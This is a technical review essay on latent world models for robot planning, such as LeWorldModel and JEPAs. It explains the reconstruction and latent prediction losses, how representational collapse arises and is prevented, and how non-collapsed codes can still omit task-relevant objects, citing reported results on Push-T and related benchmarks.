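# Reconstruction losses and the grounding of latent world models

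## Latent world models, and what grounding, collapse and drift mean

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will follow from the present situation and a proposed action, so an agent can compare several actions before taking any of them. In a latent world model, one neural network compresses each camera image or other sensor reading into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how that list changes when the agent acts. Agents built this way have driven simulated race cars, controlled simulated walking robots and played Atari games. Compression makes the method practical, since an agent may have to compare thousands of action sequences before a single decision.

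The numbers in the code have no meaning of their own, so training has to connect them to the camera image. One option is to train another network to rebuild the image from the code, and to use its errors to correct the whole system. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critiques of World Models* that a training signal of this kind, measured on observations, ties the code to the world, and that predicted codes compared only with other codes are "not directly grounded in observable data". In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train a model by comparing codes only with other codes. They suspect that rebuilding images fills the code with visual detail that control does not need.

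### One image through the model

A robot arm has to push a block across a table into a marked position, and its only sensor is a camera above the table. Maes and colleagues use a simulated version of this task, a common benchmark called Push-T, in which a moving dot represents the arm and the block is T-shaped. Each observation o is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

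The *encoder* h turns this image into the latent code z = h(o). In LeWorldModel the code has 192 numbers, 784 times fewer than the image. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, and the position of the arm or the angle of the block may be spread across many of them.

The *predictor* f takes the code z and an action a, such as a short push to the left, and returns f(z, a), an estimate of the code that the encoder will give to the next image, o′. Maes and colleagues bundle five consecutive movements into one action, so each prediction covers five time steps. On Push-T, their predictor receives the codes of the last three images, which helps because a single image does not show motion. The formulas below omit this history.

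A *decoder* g maps codes back to images. Given z, it should return the picture the camera has just taken, and given f(z, a), it should return the picture the camera would take of the table after the push. The *planner* in this example is a search procedure with no weights of its own. It runs candidate actions through the predictor and compares the resulting codes with the code of a goal image, which shows the block in its marked position.

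### The three losses

Training adjusts the networks' weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error. The data are recorded triples of an image o, the action a that followed, and the next image o′. For Push-T, Maes and colleagues use 20,000 recorded episodes and no reward signal.

The *latent prediction loss* compares two codes:

‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖

The double bars stand for distance. Xing and colleagues use the distance itself, and Maes and colleagues use its square. This loss trains the predictor and the encoder and needs no decoder. The encoder appears in both the prediction and the target, so training can lower the loss by giving every image the same code, a failure called *collapse*. Some methods apply a *stop-gradient* to the target, which means they treat h(o′) as fixed during each update and don't compute gradients through it. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or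 JEPAs, are models that learn by latent prediction without a decoder in their loss.

The *reconstruction loss* on an encoded code compares two images:

‖g(h(o)) − o‖

The reconstruction loss trains the encoder and the decoder. It includes neither the predictor nor the action, so on its own it carries no information about what pushing does to a block.

The *generative loss* makes the same kind of comparison for a predicted code:

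‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖

An error in the predicted picture passes back through the decoder, the predictor and the encoder, and trains all three. Xing and colleagues favour this loss. They call the latent prediction loss "latent reconstruction", a confusing name because that loss doesn't reconstruct any observation.

A system can train with reconstruction without using the generative loss. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) presents PlaNet, an agent that decodes the encoder's output at every time step. A separate loss term pulls the predictor's output and the encoder's output together. PlaNet's decoder also takes as input the memory that the predictor carries from step to step, so pixel errors reach that part of the predictor too. But training does not decode predictions made several steps ahead, because Hafner and colleagues say that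 doing so typically takes too much computation with images.

A decoder can also be added after the encoder is trained. Maes and colleagues fit one to the codes of LeWorldModel purely for viewing, and no update from it reaches the encoder. The formula is again ‖g(h(o)) − o‖, but only g changes. Such a decoder is a kind of *probe*, a small model that reads something out of a code without altering the encoder, and its pictures are evidence of what the encoder already kept. A decoder inside the training loss, by contrast, changes what the encoder keeps. Papers print the same sort of picture in either case, so a reader has to check which kind of decoder produced it. A viewing decoder may also make the code seem to contain more than it does. The table looks the same in every image, so the decoder can store it in its own weights and draw it even if the code holds nothing about it. Only the parts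 that vary, here the dot and the block, test the code.

### Planning with sampled actions

Once training has ended, the weights stay fixed and the planner takes over. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Encode the current camera image as z = h(o) and the goal image as z_g = h(o_g).
2. Draw 300 random sequences of five actions each from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. Roll out every sequence: apply the predictor to z and the first action, then to its own output and the second action, and so on. The resulting chain of predicted codes is a *rollout*.
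4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between the last code of its rollout and z_g.
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores, refit the distribution to them, and return to step 2, for at most 30 rounds.
6. Carry out the resulting plan, take a new camera image, and start again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general method for search by sampling. Replanning from fresh observations is called model-predictive control, and how often to replan is a design choice. Maes and colleagues execute all five actions, which take 25 time steps, before observing again and replanning. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) executes only the first action of the best sequence before it replans.

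One plan on Push-T can therefore take 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 calls to the predictor, without decoding any images. LeWorldModel completes it in under a second. But as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out for planners of this type, the latent distance alone ranks the candidates. If the encoder gives an image with the block a hand's breadth off target a code very near the goal's, the search will select that outcome, and no later step compares it with an image.

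### From World Models to JEPA

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained their system in stages. They first trained an encoder and decoder by reconstruction on frames from 10,000 random drives in a simulated racing game, then a recurrent network to predict the 32-number codes, and finally a controller with 867 parameters. PlaNet trained its encoder, predictor and decoder jointly. It chose actions by the cross-entropy method, scoring each rollout by the rewards that another network predicted from the codes, and used the decoder only for training. Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dream to Control*, could use the same reconstruction-trained model but replaced the search with a policy, a network that outputs actions directly and learns from rollouts. It averaged 823 points over 20 control tasks, against 332 for PlaNet. MuZero had no decoder. In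 *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict rewards, the value of a position and the next move. Its internal state did not have to contain enough information to rebuild the observation, yet it matched AlphaZero, a program that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in. In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed JEPA, which predicts codes from codes and needs neither pixels nor rewards in the loss. Dawid and LeCun (2023) described its hierarchical form in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. LeWorldModel is a JEPA.

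### Three questions inside the word "grounded"

Besides the decoder, these systems differ in what their designers required of the code, and the word "grounded" can refer to any of those requirements. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) gives formal conditions that correspond closely to three separate questions.

*Recoverability* means that some decoder g could reconstruct the observation from the code, so that g(h(o)) is close to o, or exactly equal to o in the formal version. For the robot, this means at least that two images with the block in different places never share a code. Collapse destroys recoverability entirely. A milder failure, *selective loss*, leaves the codes varied but drops something that matters. For example, the code might track the arm accurately but contain nothing about the block.

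*Predictive agreement* means that the predicted code f(h(o), a) matches h(o′), the code of the next observation. Ni and colleagues require the current code and action to determine the distribution of the next code, so that the rest of the history would not improve the prediction. As they note, a constant code trivially meets this condition, so predictive agreement means little without some other guarantee.

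Agreement over one step also does not ensure agreement over five. *CARE-WM* (2026) describes a mismatch in LeWorldModel, whose predictor works from encoded observations during training but increasingly from its own output during planning. With a history of three images, the fourth and fifth predictions of a rollout use only predicted codes. *Drift* is the growing gap between the predicted codes and those the encoder would assign to the images that would actually follow.

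A code has *usefulness for choice* if distances and values computed from it lead to good actions. Formally, if two histories share a code, every action must have the same optimal value in both. An action's optimal value is the expected total reward from taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards. A code may meet this standard and still be useless for reconstructing an image. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero for a related property they call value equivalence, which means that, starting from the same real situation, the total reward along a path through the model equals the total along the same path in the environment.

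Ni and colleagues prove that some of these conditions imply others. If a code suffices to predict the reward and the next observation, and the agent can update it step by step, then it also suffices to predict the reward and the next code. A code that meets this second condition also suffices for optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse. Being able to rebuild the *current* observation guarantees all these conditions only where one observation shows the full state of the environment. A camera above a table may not show the full state, for instance when the arm hides part of the block. In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing task, a single frame also left out useful information. Their simple controller scored 632 on average and wobbled through the corners when given only the code of the current frame, and scored 906 when also given the predictor's memory.

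The ordering, which seems to favour losses on observations, concerns the information in the code and not its geometry. It guarantees that some function of the code gives the right values, but the planner described above does not search for that function. It uses the squared distance to the goal's code directly. Suppose that a few of the 192 numbers track the arm and the rest track the block, and multiply the arm's numbers by a hundred. A decoder can divide them by a hundred and a predictor can work in the new units, so recoverability and predictive agreement still hold. But the planner now ranks almost any sequence that brings the arm to its position in the goal image above those that don't, wherever the block ends up.

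Something like this may happen in practice. In Two-Room, a navigation task in which a dot has to pass through a door, Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM, an earlier JEPA. Linear probes read the dot's position from both codes equally well, with a correlation of 0.996, yet PLDM planned better. Maes and colleagues suggest that the cause is the predictor or the planning procedure, not missing information in the code. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), which studies a JEPA in the same environment, makes the stronger claim in its subtitle that latent world models "encode what their planners cannot use". Its evidence comes from four trained models in one small environment, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

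Part of the dispute over reconstruction comes from treating these questions as one. Xing and colleagues mainly want predicted codes to remain checkable against the next observation. Maes and colleagues base much of their case on success at pushing the block, which averaged 96% over three training runs. That is good evidence that the code is useful for choosing actions on Push-T, but it doesn't show whether the code would register an object on the table that the task had never involved.

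## How latent prediction collapses and how it is prevented without a decoder

Before a code can register an unexpected object on the table, it has to differ from one image to the next, and the latent prediction loss does not require even that. Suppose the encoder gives every image the same code c, and the predictor returns c whatever code and action it receives. Then

‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖ = ‖c − c‖ = 0

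for every transition in the data. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, give this pair of networks as the trivial solution. No other pair can reach a lower loss, and the code carries no information about the observation. The Push-T planner could do nothing with it. The goal image would also have the code c, so all 300 sampled action sequences would score zero and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

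Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute collapse to the lack of a quantity from outside the model. An agent that learns values from rewards also trains on its own estimates, since it corrects the value of one state towards the value of the next, but each target includes a reward from the environment. In latent prediction, both the prediction and its target come from the encoder being trained. A reconstruction loss would add an outside quantity, the image, but the remedies in this section work without reconstruction.

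### Codes that shrink and codes that flatten

Collapse can also be partial. Multiplying every code by 0.1 and adjusting the predictor to the new scale cuts every error to a tenth and the squared loss to a hundredth, but the images are only as easy to tell apart as before. Shrinking the codes therefore lowers the loss without improving the predictions, and shrinking them all the way to zero gives the constant solution.

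In the other partial form, the codes stay spread out, but only along a few directions. All 192 numbers in a Push-T code might vary from image to image but remain fixed multiples of one another, so the code amounts to a single number. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this dimensional collapse, and the constant case complete collapse. A common measure is the *effective rank*, computed from the singular values of a table of codes. These describe how far the codes extend along each principal axis. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Ten equal axes give 10, and one dominant axis gives a number close to 1. Rescaling all the codes leaves the shares unchanged, so the effective rank does not detect shrinking.

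*Clin-JEPA* (2026), which applies latent prediction to patients' health records, includes a case where the two forms did not occur together. Two training runs began from an encoder whose codes had a standard deviation of 0.700, and in both runs it fell below 0.05. In one run, the average size of the code shrank 16-fold while the effective rank stayed close to its starting value. Only the other run counted as collapsed under the further diagnostics.

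A low effective rank is not always a fault. Ivashkov and colleagues trained a 64-number code on pictures of a single dot. They used a different safeguard against collapse, inverse dynamics, which requires the action taken to be recoverable from the code. Two directions carried nearly all the variation, which was enough because the dot's position has two coordinates.

Collapse is hard to detect from the training loss. In *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues trained JEPAs on tables with some entries hidden. One group of runs ended with an average loss of 0.000, an effective rank of 4.2 and a classification accuracy of 28%. With a modified predictor, the loss was higher, at 0.457, but the effective rank was 12.5 and the accuracy 43%. According to *UWM-JEPA* (2026), when an anti-collapse penalty is added, the total loss settles near the same non-zero value whether or not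 the encoder has collapsed, so the usual test is to freeze the encoder and fit a linear probe.

### A target that moves slowly

One family of remedies changes the target. Training keeps a second copy of the encoder, h̄, and after each update moves the copy's weights θ̄ a small way towards the encoder's weights θ:

θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

The target encoder h̄ is a copy of the encoder h, updated as an exponential moving average in which m is the weight kept on the copy's previous parameters. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026), a study of heart recordings, raises m from 0.996 to 1 during training. The loss compares f(h(o), a) with h̄(o′) under a stop-gradient, so gradients flow through the predictor and the encoding of the current image but not through the target. V-JEPA 2, a large video model, is trained this way. With m = 0,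 the copy is the current encoder, and only the stop-gradient remains.

None of this removes the constant solution. If both copies always output the same constant, the loss is zero and the updates stop. Maes and colleagues also object that such schemes do not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective. If these schemes avoid collapse, it must be because of the path that training takes.

Tang and colleagues analyse that path in a simplified model. The world has a finite number of states and the agent's behaviour is fixed, so actions can be left out. Each state's code is a row of k numbers in a matrix Φ, which acts as the encoder, and the predictor is a k × k matrix P. If x is the current state and y is the next (each a vector with a single 1 in that state's position), the prediction error is e = PᵀΦᵀx − Φᵀy. They assume P is always the best possible predictor for the current codes, and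 that Φ changes in infinitely small steps with a stop-gradient on the target.

A least-squares predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its inputs, so Φᵀ E[x eᵀ] = 0, where E is the average over transitions. With the target held fixed, the encoder changes at the rate dΦ/dt = −2 E[x eᵀ] Pᵀ. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives Φᵀ dΦ/dt = 0, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant.

That matrix records the lengths of Φ's k columns and the angles between them. Training can rotate the columns but cannot shrink them or bring them into line. In the constant solution every row of Φ is the same, and ΦᵀΦ has a rank of at most one. A random starting point with two or more columns has a higher rank and keeps it, so the constant solution is still a minimum of the loss but no path leads there. (With a single column the theorem gives no such protection, because a column of equal, non-zero numbers has a length too.)

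By the same algebra, removing the stop-gradient adds the term 2 E[y eᵀ] to dΦ/dt, because gradients then also flow through the target. The sum of the columns' squared lengths then falls at four times the current loss, so the code shrinks as long as its predictions are imperfect.

Tang and colleagues tested both assumptions on 100 randomly generated problems with two columns that started at right angles. Removing the stop-gradient caused the columns to begin lining up, as did keeping it but adding noise to the predictor. Ni and colleagues proved a similar theorem for linear models. In their experiments, the similarity between columns stayed several orders of magnitude smaller with a stop-gradient than without one, whether or not the target was a moving average.

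Training can still learn something within these limits. Tang and colleagues show that training steadily improves a measure of how much the code captures about the transitions between states, provided those transitions are symmetric and some further idealisations hold. The result can fail without symmetry, as in a three-state example from the same paper where the measure hardly changed from its starting value.

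It is unclear how much of this carries over to a deep network trained on camera images. The theorem needs infinitely small training steps, and Tang and colleagues observed partial collapse at ordinary learning rates. The theorem also assumes an optimal predictor, which they call a stringent requirement.

De Melo Costa and colleagues drop that requirement and ask what happens to a code that is already close to zero. The smallest version of their model has one number in each place. The encoder multiplies its input by w, the moving copy multiplies by w̄, and the predictor multiplies by p. The encoder receives a partly hidden input x₁ and the copy receives the full input x. Let v be the average of x₁² and r the average of x·x₁. Then

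dw/dt = −p²v·w + p·r·w̄

The first term shrinks the code and the second enlarges it. When the copy closely tracks the encoder, the code grows if μ = r/(pv) is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if μ is below 1. A predictor that starts with large weights therefore causes collapse. The best predictor for the current code is p = r/v. This makes μ exactly 1, so the code neither grows nor shrinks, which agrees with the theorem of Tang and colleagues.

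The speed at which the copy follows the encoder does not appear in μ, so in this model the moving average determines how quickly a code escapes from zero or sinks to it, but not which of the two happens. More than 800 training runs on tabular data support the predictor's role. In one group of runs, larger starting weights lowered a normalised accuracy score from 0.872 to 0.586. The proof covers only linear networks, and the models in the experiments predict hidden parts of an input, without actions.

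### Stuck in the early phase

The moving average can also prolong early collapse. A 2026 analysis, *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining*, describes a phase at the start of training in which the loss drops quickly while the code remains useless for any later task. It attributes this phase to the moving average keeping the target too close to the encoder, which makes prediction trivial. The phase ends when the encoder's updates outpace the smoothing. It lasted thousands of steps on both images and sensor recordings, and its length depended on the averaging rate and on how much of the input was hidden. This fits the claim that the averaging rate affects speed, although in practice a run that needs too many steps to escape may be hard to distinguish from one that never escapes.

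People who train these models already watch for the phase. In the heart-recording study, the loss fell sharply and rose again within a few epochs (passes through the data). The study treats a loss that never rises again as a typical sign of collapse. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), which studies brain recordings, treats a loss below 0.001 within the first 500 steps as a warning sign.

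It is less clear whether the phase is always temporary. *Clin-JEPA* describes its own failures as irreversible and reports that collapse was settled within a few hundred steps after the encoder began to train. Its runs started with an encoder that had already learned something and then lost it, which may be a different process from an encoder failing to start learning.

### Variance and covariance penalties

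A second family of remedies leaves the target alone and adds a penalty that the constant solution cannot escape. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced the best-known version in *VICReg* (2021). It takes a batch of codes and computes two quantities. The variance penalty is the average, over the numbers in the code, of

max(0, 1 − standard deviation across the batch)

and the covariance penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between different numbers in the code, divided by the length of the code. The prediction loss, which VICReg calls invariance, is the third term. Corrections flow through every code in the batch, targets included, and there is no stop-gradient.

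If the variance penalty is zero, every number in the code has a standard deviation of at least 1, which rules out both the constant code and the shrunken one. If the covariance penalty is also zero, no number is a multiple of another, and the code cannot collapse onto a few directions. These guarantees hold only as far as training reduces the penalties, because the prediction loss favors collapse.

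VICReg's variance and covariance penalties also allow codes that leave most of the space empty. For example, a code might consist of two numbers, where the first follows a standard normal distribution and the second is a copy of the first with its sign flipped at random half the time. Both standard deviations are 1 and the covariance is zero, so neither penalty applies, even though all the codes lie on two crossed lines.

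Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, turn this into a general objection. Under a standard model that adds a little fixed noise to the code, the information the code carries about the observation depends on its entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly the codes spread. VICReg's terms bound that entropy from above, so training can raise the bound without raising the entropy. The argument is theoretical, and they leave experiments to later work. One existing comparison, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), gives it little support, because VICReg recovered known underlying variables as well as SIGReg, the penalty that Arnez and Gomez-Villa favour.

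PLDM, the earlier JEPA from the Two-Room comparison, is built on VICReg. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) introduced PLDM for agents that have recordings of states and actions but no rewards. The version that Maes and colleagues tested has seven loss terms: the prediction loss, the two penalties, a term that keeps consecutive codes close together, a variance and a covariance penalty along each trajectory, and an inverse-dynamics term.

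### SIGReg and the test for a bell curve

SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun propose in *LeJEPA*, penalises any departure of the codes' distribution from an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same bell-curve spread in every direction. Comparing the two distributions directly in LeWorldModel's 192 dimensions would be impractical, so SIGReg compares them along one direction at a time.

1. Draw 1,024 random directions, each a vector u of length one.
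2. Project every code z_n in the batch onto each direction, which gives one number s_n = u·z_n per image and direction.
3. For each direction, compute φ(t) = (1/N) Σ exp(i·t·s_n) at a series of values of t, where N is the number of codes. This is the characteristic function of the projected numbers. For a standard bell curve it would be exp(−t²/2).
4. Add up the squared differences between the two functions, with most weight on small t, and average over the directions.

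Steps 3 and 4 are the Epps–Pulley test, a statistical test of normality from 1983. The method uses projections because two distributions that agree along every direction are identical (the Cramér–Wold theorem). In the crossed-lines example, projecting onto one of the lines sends half of the codes to exactly zero, which creates a spike that a bell curve doesn't have.

A few hundred or a thousand directions do not cover a 192-dimensional space, but drawing new ones at every training step covers more of it over time. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 new directions per step could do better than thousands of fixed ones. They chose the Epps–Pulley test over comparing moments such as mean, variance and skewness because other distributions can match any finite list of moments, and a longer list makes the gradients unstable. The test's gradient has a fixed upper limit whatever the codes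 are.

Corrections pass from the projections to every code, and then to the encoder. If the penalty reached zero in every direction, the codes could not collapse completely, shrink or flatten.

SIGReg is probably better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. In *VISReg*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) measured its gradient at different stages of collapse and found that it fades as the code collapses. Their alternative adds a penalty on the scale of the code, (1 − standard deviation)², whose gradient stays large. Near zero, SIGReg's outward push is proportional to the size of the code, so a code ten times smaller receives a tenth of the push, while the push from the scale penalty hardly changes. De Melo Costa and colleagues find that SIGReg still makes the collapsed point less stable, because it lowers the value of μ above which a code can grow.

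In *GURU* (2026), a report on an AI system for engineering work, moving-average runs often collapsed and SIGReg runs generally did not, but the model with the best score used a moving average. De Melo Costa and colleagues combined the two methods by adding SIGReg to a moving-average image model, which raised its effective rank from 107 to 186 and its accuracy from 25.2% to 29.2%. When they instead initialized the predictor to nearly copy its input, accuracy reached 31.7% with no extra loss term.

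The choice of a Gaussian is open to dispute. Balestriero and LeCun prove that it minimises certain probe errors when the probes' targets are not known in advance, but planning is a different task. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) objects that SIGReg imposes the same geometry on every environment, whatever its dynamics, and derives its own anti-collapse term from the recorded actions instead. Codes with a Gaussian distribution can also hold many different kinds of information, and *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) notes that SIGReg does not specify which information the code should keep.

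### Contrastive losses and frozen encoders

A contrastive loss makes prediction a matching task. For each predicted code ẑᵢ, the model has to pick out the true next code zᵢ′ from among the next codes of all N transitions in the batch:

−log [ exp(s(ẑᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(ẑᵢ, zⱼ′)) ]

Here s measures the similarity of two codes. If the encoder is constant, all the similarities are equal and the loss is log N, the same as for pure guessing. For a batch of 128 that is about 4.85. Any code that separates some of the images can do better, so the constant solution is no longer a minimum. Gradients usually flow through both the matching pair and the mismatched pairs, pulling the matching codes together and pushing the mismatched ones apart.

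Arnez and Gomez-Villa point out that this loss, known as InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on how much information the code reveals, so an improvement in the bound can't be illusory in the way they fear for VICReg. However, the bound can't exceed log N, and Wu and colleagues list drawbacks including biased sampling of the mismatched examples and the effort of finding hard ones.

DINO-WM avoids the problem by never training the encoder. It takes its codes from DINOv2, an image model trained beforehand on about 142 million images, and fits only a predictor:

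‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖², with h frozen

When a frozen DINOv2 encoder supplies the targets, training updates only the predictor. The targets are fixed and differ from image to image, so a constant predictor has a high loss and collapse is impossible during this training. Collapse still had to be prevented earlier, when DINOv2 was trained with a slowly moving teacher. The encoding is also large and limited to the information DINOv2 kept. LeWorldModel encodes an image in about 200 times fewer tokens, and Maes and colleagues report that this makes planning up to 48 times faster.

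### LeWorldModel's two terms

The full training objective of LeWorldModel is

‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the batch of codes and λ is 0.1. Maes and colleagues use no stop-gradient, no moving average and no pretrained network. Corrections flow through both sides of the prediction loss, which, as the algebra above shows, would shrink the code if nothing opposed it. SIGReg is the only term that does. The architecture has to leave it room to work. The last layer of the encoder normalises each code in a way that keeps SIGReg from taking effect, so Maes and colleagues add a further small layer after it.

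Maes and colleagues describe λ as the only setting that needs tuning, since the number of random directions made almost no difference. Success on Push-T stayed above 80% for values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2 and fell sharply at 0.5, where the penalty outweighed the prediction loss. PLDM has six weights to set. They tried 256 combinations on Push-T, and the best one set two of the weights to zero, so the "seven-term" model in their comparison trained with five terms. PLDM's loss curves were noisy and sometimes rose, while LeWorldModel's fell smoothly.

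Over three training runs each, the success rates on Push-T were as follows.

| Model | Safeguard against collapse | Success on Push-T (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 96.0 ± 2.8 |
| DINO-WM | frozen encoder | 92.0 ± 1.6 |
| PLDM | variance and covariance penalties, with temporal terms | 78.0 ± 5.0 |

The 18-point gap between LeWorldModel and PLDM is large, but the difference in spread is weak evidence about stability. Each run used the same 50 test problems, so one problem changes a score by two points, and three runs are too few to estimate variation well.

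Other results from Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg does not explain the whole gap in success. When they replaced the cross-entropy method with Adam, a planner that follows gradients, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM 80%. LeWorldModel fell to 78% when they removed dropout, which randomly disables parts of the predictor during training. Making the predictor larger or smaller also lowered LeWorldModel's success by about 10 to 15 points. One loss weight may be enough to prevent collapse, but planning success also depended on the planner, dropout and predictor size.

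LeWorldModel did worst by comparison in Two-Room, the simplest of the four test environments, where it fell behind both PLDM and DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may be the cause. Images in Two-Room differ essentially only in the two coordinates of a dot, but the penalty pushes the codes to spread equally across 192 dimensions. If the codes did spread this way, two directions that carried the position would account for only about 1% of the average squared distance between codes, and the planner scores its candidates by that squared distance. This would explain how probes could read the position almost perfectly from the codes even though planning with them worked poorly. *VIScore* (2026) reports that VISReg's separate scale and shape penalties can help with data of this kind, because their weights can be set independently.

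The planner may also be partly responsible for the poor performance. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied models of the LeWorldModel type with a planner that looks several steps ahead but carries out only the first part of each plan. The agent therefore never directly reaches the predicted end point used to score the plan. When they scored the end of the executed part instead, performance recovered on both Push-T and Two-Room, with no change to the code. Maes and colleagues carried out their plans in full, so this mismatch cannot explain their Two-Room result.

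## What a code that has not collapsed can still lose

SIGReg and the VICReg penalties make codes differ from one another, but they don't determine what the codes differ about. Suppose that each of the 20,000 Push-T episodes took place in a different room, with part of the room visible behind the table. An encoder could give every room its own code and leave out the arm and the block:

h(o) = b(room)

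An encoder can output a code b(room) that depends only on the room. The room stays the same throughout an episode, so a predictor that copies its input has a latent prediction loss of zero. If the codes follow a Gaussian distribution across rooms, SIGReg does not penalize them either. But all the images from one episode share the same code, so the planner cannot distinguish a finished push from one that has not begun.

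How spread out a set of codes is depends on which codes are in it. Maes and colleagues train LeWorldModel on batches of 128 short clips and apply SIGReg separately at each time step, so it compares codes from 128 different clips, most of them from different episodes. A difference between two rooms counts as much toward the spread as a difference between two positions of the block, and no loss term requires two images from the same episode to have different codes.

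Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, describe the same gap in statistical terms. The penalties act on the overall distribution of codes, whatever action led to each one, but planning depends on how the next code changes when the action changes. They also work out how much the prediction loss gains from keeping some component u of the code. If X is everything else the predictor has available and Y is the future code, the gain is the drop in squared error

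E‖Y − E[Y | X]‖² − E‖Y − E[Y | X, u]‖²

A persistent background lowers the error directly. The effect of a push depends on the action and on where the arm and the block are, so it gives a weaker training signal. The formula treats Y as fixed, but in a JEPA the encoder also produces Y. If the encoder leaves the block out of the code, the block is also missing from the target, so the omission adds nothing to the loss.

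Slow features are those that change little from one frame to the next. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues reported that JEPAs can favour a static background and fail to capture moving objects. Maes and colleagues saw the same preference early in LeWorldModel's training, when a decoder fitted to the encoder's codes produced images of slow features. The rest of the scene became recoverable as training went on. On Push-T the table looks the same in every episode, so encoding the background cannot spread the codes out.

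### A different background for every episode

The experiments in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* resemble the example of the rooms. They use OGBench-Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a cube and place it at a target. The researchers made a second version of the recordings by pasting a photograph for each episode over everything at least one metre from the camera. The photograph stayed fixed throughout the episode, and the arm, cube, actions and physics did not change. The researchers then trained LeWorldModel on each version with identical settings.

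The planner's success rate fell from 74% to 52%. In a plot of the codes, images clustered by episode and hardly at all by what the arm and the cube were doing. The probes' error for the cube's position rose from 1.27 cm with the plain background to 10.49 cm with the photographs, and their error for the arm rose from 2.74 cm to 13.01 cm. The researchers call this failure *static collapse*, but the codes stay varied, so it is a form of selective loss. The loss was only partial, since the planner still solved about half of the problems.

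The two versions differ only in their backgrounds, so this is good evidence about the cause. A failure on LIBERO-Object, a set of tasks with several objects in each scene, is harder to interpret. LeWorldModel succeeded in 14% of trials there. The researchers blame the static objects, but they had no matched version without them. DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder, succeeded in 68% of trials with the same planning procedure, so the tasks were feasible.

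An ordinary contrastive loss has the same weakness as SIGReg. If the mismatched examples come from other episodes, the background alone identifies the right match. The researchers took six alternatives from the same episode, so that every candidate had the same background, and compared the predicted change in the code with the change that led to each candidate. They also used optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves, to avoid pushing apart images that show similar motion. Adding this loss to LeWorldModel raised success to 78% with the photographs and to 54% on LIBERO-Object. When they treated all the alternatives as equally wrong, success was 56% and 34%, so most of the gain with the photographs depended on the flow. The method assumes a static background, because a moving one would distort the flow.

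### When actions change few pixels

Selective loss can also occur when the background is plain. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a pushing task like Push-T but with several small objects instead of one large block. Under random actions, 0.37% of the image changes per prediction step on SLIM, against 0.64% on Push-T. The pusher in SLIM rarely hits anything, and an object moves about one pixel over 25 steps, while the T-shaped block in Push-T moves 27.

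In tests by Strohm and colleagues, LeWorldModel solved 98% of Push-T problems but only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM. A probe for the pusher's position was off by 163 pixels, compared with about 165 for guessing the average position. The team measured how strongly predictions respond to actions by running 32 random actions from the same starting code and dividing the variance of the predicted codes by their average squared distance from the starting code. The ratio was 0.67 on Push-T and 0.0004 on SLIM. On SLIM, the predictor returned almost the same code for every action, so the planner's scores were almost equal too. Multiplying or dividing the weight of SIGReg by three did not help.

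Their explanation is that leaving out the moving bodies barely affects the prediction loss, because the bodies account for so little of the change between frames. They tested this by altering the simulator. When they doubled the objects' radius, LeWorldModel failed all 400 trials, because the objects still rarely moved. Lighter objects and a larger, faster pusher raised the share of changing pixels to 1.10% and then 1.65%, and success rose to 10% and then 53%. Visible movement therefore seems to matter more than size, at least on SLIM. But the share of changing pixels does not predict success across tasks, since LeWorldModel plans well on Push-T at about 0.6%.

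The code may omit even an object that moves a lot. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on scenes with a white ball that bounces around by itself and a red ball that moves only when the agent acts. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. Across pairs of images, the distance between codes had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the distance between the white ball's positions, but −0.0008 with the distance between the red ball's positions. Planning succeeded in 1.1% of trials. Adding a loss that required the code to contain both balls' positions raised the success rate to 92.4%.

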